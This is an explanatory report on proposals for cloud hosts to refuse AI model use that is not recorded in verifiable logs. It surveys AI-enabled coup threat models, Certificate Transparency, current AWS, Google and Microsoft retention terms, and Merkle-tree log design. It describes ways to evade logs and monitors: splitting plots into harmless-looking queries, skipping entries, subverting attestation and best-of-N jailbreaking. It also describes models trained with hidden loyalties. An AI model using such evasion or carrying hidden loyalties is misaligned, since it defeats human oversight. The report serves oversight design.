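# Cloud hosts and verifiable usage logs for frontier AI models

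## What would it mean for a cloud host to refuse unlogged use?

Frontier AI models are the most capable current general-purpose models, and only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These developers need huge numbers of specialised computers and rent many of them from cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The same cloud companies also sell access to the finished models. A bank that already buys computing from Amazon can send questions to Anthropic's model Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's catalogue of AI models, and pay for the answers on its Amazon bill. Microsoft has a similar catalogue called Foundry, and Google's, formerly Vertex AI, is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. A cloud company is a host whether it serves a model to customers or rents out the machines the model runs on. Google both develops and hosts its Gemini models.

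A usage log for an AI model records which account queried which model and when, and sometimes the text of the prompt and the answer. Companies also sell zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store the prompt or the answer once the model has replied. Whoever keeps a log can normally also edit it or omit entries. A log is verifiable if someone other than its keeper can check it for alterations and missing entries.

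Under a proposed rule, called a logging condition, cloud hosts would refuse to run a query, or a whole workload such as a developer's use of a hundred thousand chips, unless that use is recorded in a log that outsiders can check. The rule would apply equally to start-ups, intelligence agencies and the developer's own chief executive.

Refusing unlogged use leaves open what each log entry contains and who may read it. If an entry held only the account, the model, the time and the amount of computing, an investigator could learn that somebody in a minister's office ran a model through the night, but not what they asked. Including the text of the exchanges would make the log far more useful but also far more dangerous, since it could then hold trade secrets or medical histories. A regulator, a court, an auditor or some combination of these might be allowed to read the log.

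### The fear of secret use

Much of the case for the rule comes from writing about seizures of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could weaken an old check on people who seek power. Anyone who wants to take over a state, or undermine its institutions from high office, needs soldiers, police, officials and engineers to cooperate, and those people can refuse, leak or stall. If AI systems could do their work, a would-be ruler would need far fewer willing people.

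Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Somebody could plant a hidden loyalty in a model during training, so that it serves one person's interests while others deploy it in good faith. Or a very small group could get exclusive access to capabilities that matter in a coup, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They worry most about leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. These are forecasts about systems much more capable than those that existed when they published.

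Secret use matters most where access is exclusive. Suppose that a chief executive and two engineers have a copy of their company's newest model without the training to refuse harmful requests, and they set thousands of instances to work on a plan for several months. They could do this without their colleagues or the government knowing. If every run left a log entry that the three could not erase, they would have to either accept that the evidence exists or bring more people into the plot, such as the log's keeper, an auditor or someone on the host's staff. Each extra person might refuse or leak the plan, so the log restores a little of the old dependence on other people's cooperation. It does the same when a minister's office uses a model under a government contract, provided that somebody outside the ministry can read the log.

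The log does much less against the other dangers on the list. A president who uses AI openly, with the support of a compliant legislature, isn't hiding anything that a log would reveal. A model with a planted loyalty may act on it in response to requests that look ordinary in the log, although a log of the developer's activity during training might help investigators find out afterwards who planted it. A host's log would not cover a stolen copy of the model running on someone else's machines. A careful plotter could also break the work into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts.

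Even a perfect usage log can't stop a coup by itself. Someone has to read it in time and have the authority to act on it, and if the coup succeeds, its leaders will control the log.

A usage log is more plausible as a check on company insiders and minor officials than on a determined state. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement of AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already have in commercial production, but that readiness holds only against a cooperative deployer (the party that operates the model) and users of low or medium capability. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer, which is close to the adversary that Davidson and his co-authors fear most. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty, agreed exactly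 on five and was one step more conservative on the other two.

### Why a log needs someone who refuses

If logging is optional, customers planning harm will not log their use, so the log will omit the activity it exists to record. Logging works only if someone refuses unlogged use.

Chrome already refuses unlogged web certificates, the digital documents that let a browser tell a bank's real site from an imitation. After intruders got DigiNotar, a certificate issuer, to produce fraudulent certificates in 2011, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that accept new entries but never delete old ones. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, describes how site owners can search the logs for certificates they never authorised. At first, leaving a certificate out of the logs had little consequence, but Chrome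 tightened its rules in steps. According to Cobalt's *Certificate Transparency*, an older copy of the same guide, unlogged certificates of the highest grade lost their special status from January 2015, Chrome rejected new unlogged certificates from the issuer Symantec from June 2016, and the rule then widened to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. A US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, dates the start of general enforcement to 24 July 2018, with Chrome version 68. Nearly every issuer now logs its certificates routinely.

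Certificate Transparency logs existed for years before they were widely used. They became close to universal once a widely used browser blocked connections to sites that could not show proof of a log entry. Who could block unlogged AI queries in the same way?

A web certificate is useful only if other people's browsers accept it. Its issuer can create it in secret, but browsers can reject it for lacking a log entry when someone tries to use it on the public. With an AI model, the person who asked can read the answer and act on it without a third party ever having the chance to reject it. Unlogged use therefore has to be refused before the machines compute the answer, by someone positioned between the user and the machines.

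Few parties are in a position to refuse unlogged use. The developer can turn away any outside customer, but its own leaders are among the people the log is meant to monitor. A government could order a refusal, but the log is meant to monitor its officials too. Chip makers might one day build checks into the hardware. That leaves the host, a separate company with its own staff and control of the power supply.

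Ansari traces the idea of using hosts in this way to Lennart Heim and colleagues, who argued that companies renting out computing power can act as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for frontier AI. They based their argument on model training, where the customers are few, large and easy to identify. Ansari thinks the argument also applies to queries in principle, but says nobody has worked out how to apply it in practice, since queries are tiny, arrive in huge numbers and often come from automated programs.

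Certificate Transparency is an encouraging precedent, but three of its features do not transfer easily.

Certificate Transparency logs are completely public. Chromium's guide says that Chrome does not support hiding domain names in publicly trusted certificates, because concealment would help attackers and untrustworthy issuers. Nobody could publish everyone's AI prompts that way. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy obstacles to governing AI through computing power, and adds that these obstacles are greater when each query is monitored. A log of AI use would therefore have to hide most of its contents from most readers, which would remove some of the scrutiny that made the certificate logs work.

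The certificate logs also have readers who can spot errors. A wrongly issued certificate identifies its potential victim, such as a bank, which knows which certificates it requested and can recognize one it didn't. No one is in that position with a stranger's AI queries, because the log entry for an official's late-night session identifies only the official and not anyone the session might harm.

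The exemptions are perhaps the most awkward part of the comparison. Chrome's rule covers only issuers that browsers trust by default. A company may run its own private issuer for its internal sites without logging anything, and may also switch off the check for chosen addresses on devices it manages. This is sensible for internal websites, but the equivalent for AI would exempt a developer's internal use of its own models, which is the use that the chief executive in the earlier example would rely on.

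Proving what is in a log is mathematically practical. *Right to History (2026)*, a proposal for recording the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), cites an earlier result by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only about three kilobytes. It applies the certificate design to agents' actions on a single machine, and claims to be the first to do so. However, a compact proof of what is in a log does not make anyone record events there.

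### Four ways to host a model

How much a host could refuse depends on what it is hosting. Four arrangements are in use, and the host can see less in each successive one.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What the host can see | What the host could refuse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed model service | The host | Account, time, prompt and answer | A single query, a customer or a model | Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock |
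| Developer-run endpoint | The developer, on the host's platform | Sign-in, billing and volume of use; ordinarily not the text | A customer's access, or the model's place in the catalogue | Claude in Microsoft Foundry |
| Rented cluster | The developer, with its own software | Number of machines, power draw, network traffic | The machines, in whole or in large blocks | Anthropic's use of Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built |
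| Developer-owned data centre | The developer | Nothing, as there is no host | Nothing | Meta's own data centres |

In a managed model service, the host is in much the same position as the browser. For every Claude model up to Opus 4.8, Bedrock kept prompts and answers inside Amazon's systems, and the model's maker never saw them (InfoQ, 2026). Amazon's software handles each query, so it could in principle check for a log entry before letting the model answer. It could also refuse only one account or one kind of use.

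The developer-run endpoint looks almost the same to a customer. Microsoft advertises Claude in Foundry as a service that customers buy through their existing Azure account, with Microsoft's login system, access controls and billing, and Microsoft's data centres process the queries. But Anthropic operates the model and handles the customer's data. Microsoft can tell who signed in and how much they used, so a logging condition would have to work either at the login, by admitting only customers who accept a log, or in the contract with Anthropic. Microsoft may have some access to the text, because it also sells control software that can block a model's response before a user sees it. But customers install that software for their own use, and a customer with something to hide would leave it out.

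When a developer rents a cluster, it installs its own software, and the host can see that the machines are busy, how much electricity they draw and how much data moves in and out. The host cannot ordinarily tell a researcher's experiment from a plot, or even distinguish training from answering queries with much confidence. It can therefore withhold machines but cannot decline individual queries. When a developer owns its data centre, no outside host can refuse, so the proposal's reach depends on how much frontier use still happens on computers the developer doesn't own.

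This ordering is unfortunate for anyone worried about coups. Outside customers, including many government offices, use the managed services and developer-run endpoints, where hosts can see the most. A developer's own staff can instead use the model through internal tools on rented or company-owned machines, where hosts see little or nothing.

### Who makes the demand

A logging condition can mean two different demands. A developer might supply a model to its hosts only if they make customers accept logging, or a host might supply machines to a developer only if the developer logs its own use.

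Developers already require that customers' use be logged. For its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, Anthropic requires by default that prompts and answers be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. According to Anthropic's privacy guidance, the rule changes things only for customers who had zero data retention. InfoQ found that Bedrock's data setting for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, permits only one value, which sends the customer's data out of Amazon's systems. Securosis, in a commentary hostile to the change, stresses that the requirement is Anthropic's and not Amazon's.

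A host now refuses a frontier model to customers who will not let anyone keep their prompts. This shows that a host can build such a refusal into an ordinary commercial service, but it is still some way from the proposal. Anthropic wants the data to catch new attacks and attempts to get round its safeguards, so the rule helps the developer monitor outsiders. The records go to the developer, even if the person to worry about runs it, and retention by itself gives no third party a way to check them. Automatic deletion after the retention period also suits detecting abuse better than investigating a conspiracy that might take a year.

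Refusing unlogged use remains a proposal. Under it, Amazon, for example, would rent Anthropic a cluster only if Anthropic employees' queries, including the chief executive's, entered a log that the company could not secretly edit. One argument for involving an outsider is that when a developer uses its own model internally, the same company trains the model, runs it, queries it and keeps the records. With web certificates, by contrast, the issuer, the log's operator, the browser's maker and the site's owner are usually different organisations, and each has some reason to catch the others' mistakes or misconduct. On a rented cluster, the host is the nearest party that does not answer to the developer's management.

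People who want more scrutiny of internal use have tended to look to governments for it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use (2026)* proposes that developers report on, among other things, the risk of employees misusing or stealing internal models. It notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Developers would give the evidence mainly to regulators, in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit a detailed account of the defences. A host would be one more organisation holding that sensitive account, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build models that compete with those of the developers they rent to. Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to want Google's cloud division to see what its researchers ask Claude. Any workable system for hosts to check usage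 logs would have to show them that the entries exist without revealing the text.

The host would also have to trust the log entries, because on a rented cluster the developer's software writes them and could skip some. Ansari lists this kind of cheating among the threats from deployers, who might subvert attestation (the technical proof of what software a machine is running) or lie about which model is answering. A browser can examine the certificate it receives, but a cloud host would see a busy machine and a log showing nothing unusual. If the host suspected a gap, its direct remedy would be to cut off machines that may also be serving many thousands of the developer's ordinary customers.

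## What do Amazon, Google and Microsoft already demand before they serve a frontier model?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already refuse some queries if their record-keeping conditions aren't met. They apply these conditions only to outside customers and only for some models, mainly because Anthropic requires it. Amazon rewrote its terms more than once in 2026, so any description of them is accurate only as of a particular date.

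Anthropic's retention rule covers its most capable models. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 joined the list on 9 June, version 5.1 of each on 31 August and version 5.2 of each on 9 November. Fable is on general sale. Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, and only approved partners can use it. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models are not on the list, so customers with zero data retention can keep using them.

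Anthropic wants all the traffic, not just the suspicious part, because some attacks show up only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (as of 23 October 2026). In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Software that discards each query after checking it can't compare it with later ones.

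Each host carries out the rule with its own machinery, and Amazon has documented its version in the most detail.

### How Bedrock refuses a query

The customer chooses how much storage and review to permit, and Bedrock refuses to run a model if that choice is not on the model's list of accepted choices. The 23 November 2026 version of *Data retention*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud division), ranks four choices, which AWS calls modes, from strictest to most permissive.

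| Mode | What the customer permits | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores no prompts or answers and shares none | Refused | Runs, nothing stored |
| `default` | AWS may store text for safety checks if the model's terms call for it, but does not pass it to the developer | Refused | Runs, nothing stored |
| `aws_review` | AWS may store text and its own staff may read it | Runs, text stored for up to 30 days | Runs, nothing stored |
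| `provider_data_share` | AWS may also share text with the developer, though it no longer does so | Runs, text stored for up to 30 days | Runs, nothing stored |

The mode a customer chooses limits what AWS may do, but what AWS stores depends on the model. The model's `allowed_modes` list contains every mode at or above the minimum that the model needs. If the list includes `none`, AWS stores nothing, however permissive the customer's mode. If the list starts at `default`, AWS stores the text but does not share it with the developer. If it starts at `aws_review`, AWS stores the text and its staff may read it.

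Before checking the list, Bedrock works out which mode applies to the query. A customer can set one mode for a whole account and a different one for a project, a subdivision of the account. A fifth value, `inherit`, means that the customer has made no choice at that level. Bedrock uses the project's mode if the customer chose one, otherwise the account's, and otherwise the model's default. AWS calls the result the effective mode. Each setting covers one geographic region, so a choice made for Virginia has no effect in Stockholm.

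Bedrock blocks the request if the effective retention mode is stricter than the model's minimum. At the bedrock-mantle entry point, the model appears as "unavailable", with the retention mode as the reason. At the other entry point, bedrock-runtime, the request fails with a ValidationException error.

Suppose a hospital group has set its account to `none` and left its projects at `inherit`. When one of its programmers sends a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Bedrock applies the account's setting, `none`. Fable 5's list of allowed modes contains only `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`, so Bedrock rejects the request. If the programmer sends the same prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, the mode is still `none`, but Opus 4.8's list contains all four modes, so Bedrock returns a response and stores nothing.

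If the group decides it needs Fable 5 and changes the account to `aws_review`, Fable 5 starts working and AWS stores what the hospital's staff type into it and what it returns. AWS still stores no text from Opus 4.8 in the same account. Anyone in the group who wants to avoid a record can therefore use Opus 4.8 under the same login, though it is a somewhat weaker model.

Bedrock also refuses customers who have not explicitly agreed to storage, even if they never asked for privacy. *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026), from the Japanese cloud services company Classmethod, describes an engineer's attempt to use Fable 5 on 5 July 2026 with the setting still at `inherit`. Bedrock listed the model as unavailable until the engineer changed the mode. The engineer had opted in weeks earlier, but at the other entry point, which had a separate setting at the time.

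AWS also lets a customer's administrators restrict this setting with a policy that either allows only the `none` mode or allows storage but forbids human review. Under either policy, the Covered Models stay unavailable to the whole organisation.

All this is close to a logging condition in a working commercial service. Bedrock checks that the customer has agreed to a record being kept, but none of the steps that AWS describes holds back the model's answer until the record exists. AWS is responsible for storing the record once the customer has consented. Chrome, by comparison, requires proof that a certificate has been logged before it opens the page.

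AWS can also make exceptions through the same list. If it approves zero data retention for an account and a particular model, `none` appears in that model's list for that account, and the refusal no longer applies. On 23 October 2026, AWS's *Data retention* directed customers who wanted an exemption for Claude to Anthropic, which managed eligibility. A month later, AWS was telling them to ask AWS instead and had tied the exemption to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that will let eligible customers keep the monitoring data in storage they control.

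### How the records came to stay with Amazon

In June, using Fable 5 on Bedrock meant sending prompts to Anthropic. By the autumn, AWS was keeping them instead. This changed who holds the log, so the date matters, but AWS does not seem to have announced one.

Before Fable 5, Bedrock kept no prompts or answers by default. On 3 June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text by type of harm, scored prompts and answers, and AWS might pass the resulting statistics to the developer. No human read the text, and Bedrock neither stored nor shared it. But ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that the AWS Service Terms of 1 June already newly allowed Amazon to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations.

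When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, AWS's launch post told customers that they had to opt in to `provider_data_share` and that Anthropic required 30-day retention and human review. On 16 June, AWS's *Data retention* listed `provider_data_share` as the only mode that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would accept, and `aws_review` did not yet exist. The guide was inconsistent about older models. It listed Opus 4.8 as accepting `default` and `provider_data_share` but not `none`, which, read literally, would have shut the hospital group out of Opus 4.8 too. Yet it also said that nothing had changed for models released before Fable 5. The November list, with all four modes, removes the contradiction.

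On 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July. In Classmethod's test on 5 July, `provider_data_share` was still the only permitted mode, so the data-sharing rule still applied.

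The first sign of a change came from Anthropic. By 26 July, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* stated that retained data from Bedrock customers stays in AWS. Amazon's contract changed later. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that the AWS Service Terms still had a sentence on 21 August about transferring customers' content to Anthropic for abuse detection, and that the sentence was gone by 2 September. ConductAtlas' advice to consumers still refers to consenting to have content sent to Anthropic, but AWS's guide now rules out such transfers.

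AWS launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, with a notice that Anthropic had designated it a Covered Model (AWS, 2026). In a longer launch post, AWS asked for the `aws_review` setting, under which Amazon personnel do the review and nothing is shared with the developer. Classmethod's engineer switched an account to `aws_review` that evening, Greenwich time. The account had been set to `provider_data_share` since 9 June, according to Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

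So the new mode appeared between 5 July and 1 September, and the contract changed to match between 21 August and 2 September. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* doesn't narrow these ranges. On 31 August it had 15 entries for 2026, including corrections to sample code, but none concerned the retention modes. The best single date for the change is 1 September, when AWS told customers to use the new arrangement. Anthropic's July wording suggests that sharing may have stopped earlier, but the statement that data "stays in" AWS could refer to where the copy is stored, not who can see it.

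AWS now calls `provider_data_share` a legacy mode and treats it as equivalent to `aws_review`, but has not removed it. Customers who chose it in June don't need to do anything, and it is still the most permissive setting. AWS says it does not share content with developers "today". If AWS resumed sharing, those customers would already have given permission.

The move helps anyone who wants an independent record of how Claude is used. If only Anthropic logs its customers' use, Anthropic has the only record. Amazon now holds the text of what its customers ask Claude, and Amazon doesn't answer to Anthropic's management. However, Amazon's record doesn't cover Anthropic's own staff, because they don't go through Bedrock.

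AWS's terms are also somewhat loose about what it keeps and reads. According to the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood on 4 November 2026, software analyses all the stored traffic and staff look only at what the classifiers flag. The retention guide is broader and lets AWS review the data "on any request". AWS keeps text for up to 30 days, whereas Anthropic requires at least 30 days, so the two agree only if AWS keeps text for the full period. A maximum helps protect customers' privacy, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will still be there when an investigator needs it.

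Amazon customers can also buy Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, an endpoint that Anthropic runs. Anthropic handles the retained data under the same controls as when it sells to customers directly. Two officials who use the same model and are both billed by Amazon may therefore leave their records with different companies.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

AWS treats OpenAI's models more lightly. According to its European page of 4 November, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. The page describes this storage for all of OpenAI's models except four that OpenAI has released for anyone to download. Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for zero data retention.

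Because the classifier determines which text is stored, a customer whose questions look harmless leaves no stored text. This may be enough for catching fraudsters who write plainly, but when someone splits a plot into innocent-looking questions, the record lacks the text needed to piece it together. The record also can't be used to check whether the classifier missed something.

AWS does not explain why it treats the two developers' models differently. The difference follows from Anthropic's insistence on keeping everything, a rule AWS has not extended to other models on its own initiative. This suggests that AWS does what each developer asks, though Google's terms complicate that interpretation.

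### Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Google uses a contract where Amazon uses a software setting. Before a project can use certain models on Google's platform, someone must agree to the Advanced AI Safety Addendum, a supplement to Google's ordinary terms. According to Google Cloud's description of 23 November 2026, this happens once per project in Model Garden, Google's online catalogue. The person agreeing must hold a particular administrative permission and confirm that they can bind their organisation. An organisation can prevent its staff from agreeing by withholding that permission or blocking the models.

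After that, Google logs every prompt and response and stores them for up to 30 days, solely to monitor for abuse. It keeps them in the region the customer chose for the project and does not train models on them. The customer's own encryption keys, which some companies use to stop a cloud provider from reading stored data, do not apply to these logs. Automated tools search the logs for abuse, and Google employees may then read flagged prompts and contact the customer. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, Google may suspend its access to the AI platform or to all of Google Cloud.

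The addendum covers these models from other developers:

- all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable;
- Claude Opus from version 4.7 and Claude Sonnet from version 5, but only when the customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and has switched on the advanced setting;
- all versions of OpenAI's GPT Astra, GPT Sol, GPT Terra and GPT Luna.

Google's own models mostly fall under lighter terms.

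The OpenAI entries differ surprisingly between hosts. In November, Google was logging every exchange with OpenAI's models, while AWS, according to its page from earlier that month, was keeping only flagged traffic from OpenAI's proprietary models. The developer is the same and the product names overlap, so the difference must come from the host or from its deal with OpenAI. Neither company explains it. A host can serve a frontier model under a stricter logging rule than its rival applies to the same developer and still find customers, at least for now.

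Under the 28 May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a customer's agreement counts as an instruction to Google to store data, regardless of any choices or permissions the customer gave before. The addendum was therefore in place at least twelve days before Anthropic's retention rule took effect. By 25 August, it applied to anything Google designates as Advanced AI, unless Google agrees otherwise in writing, and Google promised 30 days' notice before adding a feature that is already on general sale. Google can therefore extend logging to more models without negotiating a new contract with each customer.

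The developer, by contrast, decides whether to grant an exemption. Google tells customers that some developers offer zero data retention for specific models, which exempts an approved project from the entire addendum. Customers start by contacting their Google account team. An exemption may not be possible for some features.

Claude Fable 5 required further steps at launch. On 9 June Google Cloud asked customers on its standard online terms to answer questions about their company and intended use, and to accept Anthropic's terms and Google's marketplace terms. Customers with a privately negotiated offer accepted that offer instead. All customers then had to turn on sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic in each location where they wanted to run the model. Google attributed this requirement to Section F of Anthropic's Service Specific Terms.

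Google and Anthropic appear to disagree about what happens to the data. Google's page of 23 November still says that customers must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic requires it. Anthropic's support page of 23 October says that data retained through Google's platform stays in Google Cloud.

The two statements are consistent if Anthropic is describing where the record is stored and Google is describing who can use it. In Google's general account of the addendum, both Google and the developer run automated tools over the logged data, so Anthropic's software could examine the logs while they remain on Google's machines. Anthropic probably didn't mean to deny that sharing happens, since its own terms were the stated reason for the sharing step in June.

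Google's sentence may also be outdated. It names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models from June, although the addendum now covers every version. A similar requirement on Bedrock had disappeared by September. In early August, Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* left the handling of data for those models to Google. The later versions may therefore have no sharing step. The safest reading is that Google stores the record for all the Covered Models it runs, and that Anthropic can examine it at least for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic might also be able to examine it for the newer versions, because the wording about developers' tools is general.

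Like Amazon, Google sells Claude in two ways. In September, Google Cloud distinguished between models that Google manages, with processing inside its own boundary, and models that Anthropic manages, which customers access with their Google login and pay for through Google billing. The statements above about data staying in Google Cloud apply to the Google-managed models.

### Microsoft's two sets of terms

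Microsoft applies one set of terms to the models that it sells itself, which include OpenAI's, and leaves Claude to Anthropic.

OpenAI's models come with two protections. Guardrails are filters that check prompts and answers in real time and can block them. Abuse monitoring looks for forbidden use of the service. Under the terms that Microsoft published on 11 June 2026, any customer can adjust how sensitive the guardrails are, but needs approval to turn them partly or fully off or to modify abuse monitoring. Only customers and partners who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply, and they must meet further requirements. Some advanced models may have stricter criteria for switching the monitoring off.

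Most customers must therefore accept monitoring to get access. A small company that objects can't apply for an exemption, so its only alternative is to buy a model elsewhere. Microsoft's page on exemption applications does not state how much text the monitoring stores or for how long, so it is unclear from the page whether ordinary, unflagged use leaves a record.

The application rules favour large organisations, and so do the exemptions on the other clouds. Amazon and Google both send customers who want zero data retention to their account team. This makes commercial sense, because a bank or ministry has duties of confidentiality and the host can check who it is dealing with. But powerful people tend to work in these organisations, and a government department with a large contract may find it easier to avoid leaving a full record than a small developer with no account manager. The exemptions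 are reasonable if the aim is to catch criminals who sign up with a credit card, but they are poorly suited to detecting secret use by officials.

Claude in Foundry works differently because Anthropic, not Microsoft, operates it. In late August, Microsoft was advertising zero data retention for sensitive work, but that offer does not extend to the Covered Models by default. According to Anthropic's support page, customers choose retention for each Azure subscription, the unit in which Microsoft groups a customer's services and bills. A customer with zero data retention must create a separate subscription to use a Covered Model.

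Anthropic's retention rule is broader on Azure than on Bedrock because it applies to a whole subscription rather than to listed models. Anthropic does not offer zero data retention in any Azure subscription that can reach a Covered Model. On a plain reading, a subscription that opens up Fable 5 gives up zero data retention for its older Claude models too. The hospital group on Bedrock could use Fable 5 and still leave no text behind with Opus 4.8, but on Azure it would have to keep two subscriptions, one with records and one without. This is a modest inconvenience for an administrator, and it doesn't stop anyone from staying out of the log, since the old subscription still works with the older models.

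Microsoft does not decide which organisations are exempt from Anthropic's rule. Its application form covers models that Microsoft sells, while Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider contacts organisations that qualify for the temporary exemption under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The exemption covers an organisation's internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to exempt customers, so it can block their requests even though it stores none of the text.

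### Terms by host

The terms below are those in force in November 2026, except for Microsoft's terms for OpenAI models, which date from June.

| Host and models | What the host or developer logs | Who holds it | For how long | Who can be exempt | Who imposed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Covered Models | All prompts and answers | Amazon | Up to 30 days | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, until 31 December 2026 | Anthropic |
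| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | No text | Nobody | Not applicable | No exemption needed | Not applicable |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's proprietary models | Only traffic that a classifier flags | Amazon | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers who ask their AWS account team | AWS does not attribute it |
| Google Cloud, Advanced AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and answers | Google; Anthropic can examine them at least for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Up to 30 days | Projects that the developer approves | Google, by contract; Anthropic also requires it for Covered Models |
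| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Use, for abuse monitoring; the amount of stored text is unclear | Microsoft | No period given | Customers with an account team or in an eligible programme, after approval | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude Covered Models | All prompts and answers | Anthropic | At least 30 days | Organisations that Anthropic accepts for temporary zero data retention | Anthropic |

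## Could anyone outside the host check that the logs are complete?

Nobody outside the host can currently check that the logs are complete. Amazon, Google and Anthropic store prompts and answers for their own abuse checks, and their retention terms give regulators, courts and customers no way to test the record. Checking whether a stored entry has changed would be easy. Detecting that the host never logged an entry is much harder, and it matters more for catching secret use.

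A log that outsiders could rely on needs five properties.

| Property | Meaning | The logs that hosts and developers retain today |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed an entry since it was written | The keeper promises this |
| Completeness | Every query has an entry | Customers with zero data retention leave no text, and neither does anyone using Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock |
| True user | The entry names whoever really asked | It names an account, project or key, which several people or programs may share |
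| True model | The entry names the model that really answered | The keeper's own software fills in the name |
| Outside checking | Someone other than the keeper can test the other four | No general way to do so |

Whether a log is unaltered, whether it is complete, and whether it identifies the user are largely independent. A log that nobody has tampered with can still omit a minister's queries, and even if it includes them all, it can record them under the name of a shared service.

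Developers have recently made it easier to tell who sent a request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since August 2026 customers have been able to create access keys that belong to one person or automated service, though the older keys that a whole team can share still work. In October Anthropic added user profiles, which let a company that resells Claude state which of its customers sent each request. The reseller supplies the name, so the entry is only as accurate as the reseller's records.

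### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Integrity is the easiest property to check. The method uses hash functions, which are public procedures that turn a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which Certificate Transparency uses, produces 32 bytes. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A regulator who has the hash of a log entry can later tell whether the entry has changed, even without having read it before.

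Short texts need extra protection because someone with the hash of a one-word prompt could hash dictionary words until one matched. Good log software therefore adds a long random number to each text before hashing and stores the number with the text.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own text and the previous entry's hash. Altering Monday's entry changes its hash, which changes Tuesday's, and so on to the end. The keeper can still cheat by recalculating the hashes from that point on, so a chain protects the log only if an outsider already has a copy of a later hash. A chain is also slow to check, because confirming one old entry means working through all the entries between it and the trusted hash.

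A Merkle tree is much quicker to check. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each entry, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into one value called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the keeper supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. The reader hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and checks that the outcome matches the root. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size.

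The keeper regularly publishes a signed tree head, which is the root and the number of entries, digitally signed by the keeper. A consistency proof then shows that a later tree contains the earlier one unchanged. Vega's *Transparency log*, the guide to a small software project that uses this design, says the proof shows that the log "only ever grew".

A dishonest keeper could still maintain two trees, each passing its own consistency checks, and show one to the customer and the other to the regulator. The defence is a witness, an independent organisation that signs a root only if it extends the last root it saw. Readers who require signatures from the same witnesses can be confident they are looking at the same tree. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, written for engineers who build such systems, warns that people often skip one of the checks and assume the log is verified. It also distinguishes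 checking that the operator behaves correctly from checking that the entries are safe to rely on.

### A million queries a day

A host that serves a million queries a day, with 40 kilobytes of text in each prompt and answer together, would handle 40 gigabytes of text a day. The hashes of all the entries, at 32 bytes each, would take up 32 megabytes. An inclusion proof would need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because doubling one entry 20 times gives slightly more than a million. The regulator would need to keep only the 32-byte daily root.

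The full text comes to 40 gigabytes a day, or 1.2 terabytes over 30 days. Amazon's list price for ordinary storage in Virginia has long been about 2.3 US cents per gigabyte per month. At that rate, 30 days of text costs about $28 a month to store, and a year of hashes costs less than 30 cents a month. Amazon also charges about half a cent per thousand files written, so storing every query as a separate file would add about $150 a month, but a host can avoid nearly all of that charge by putting many queries in each file.

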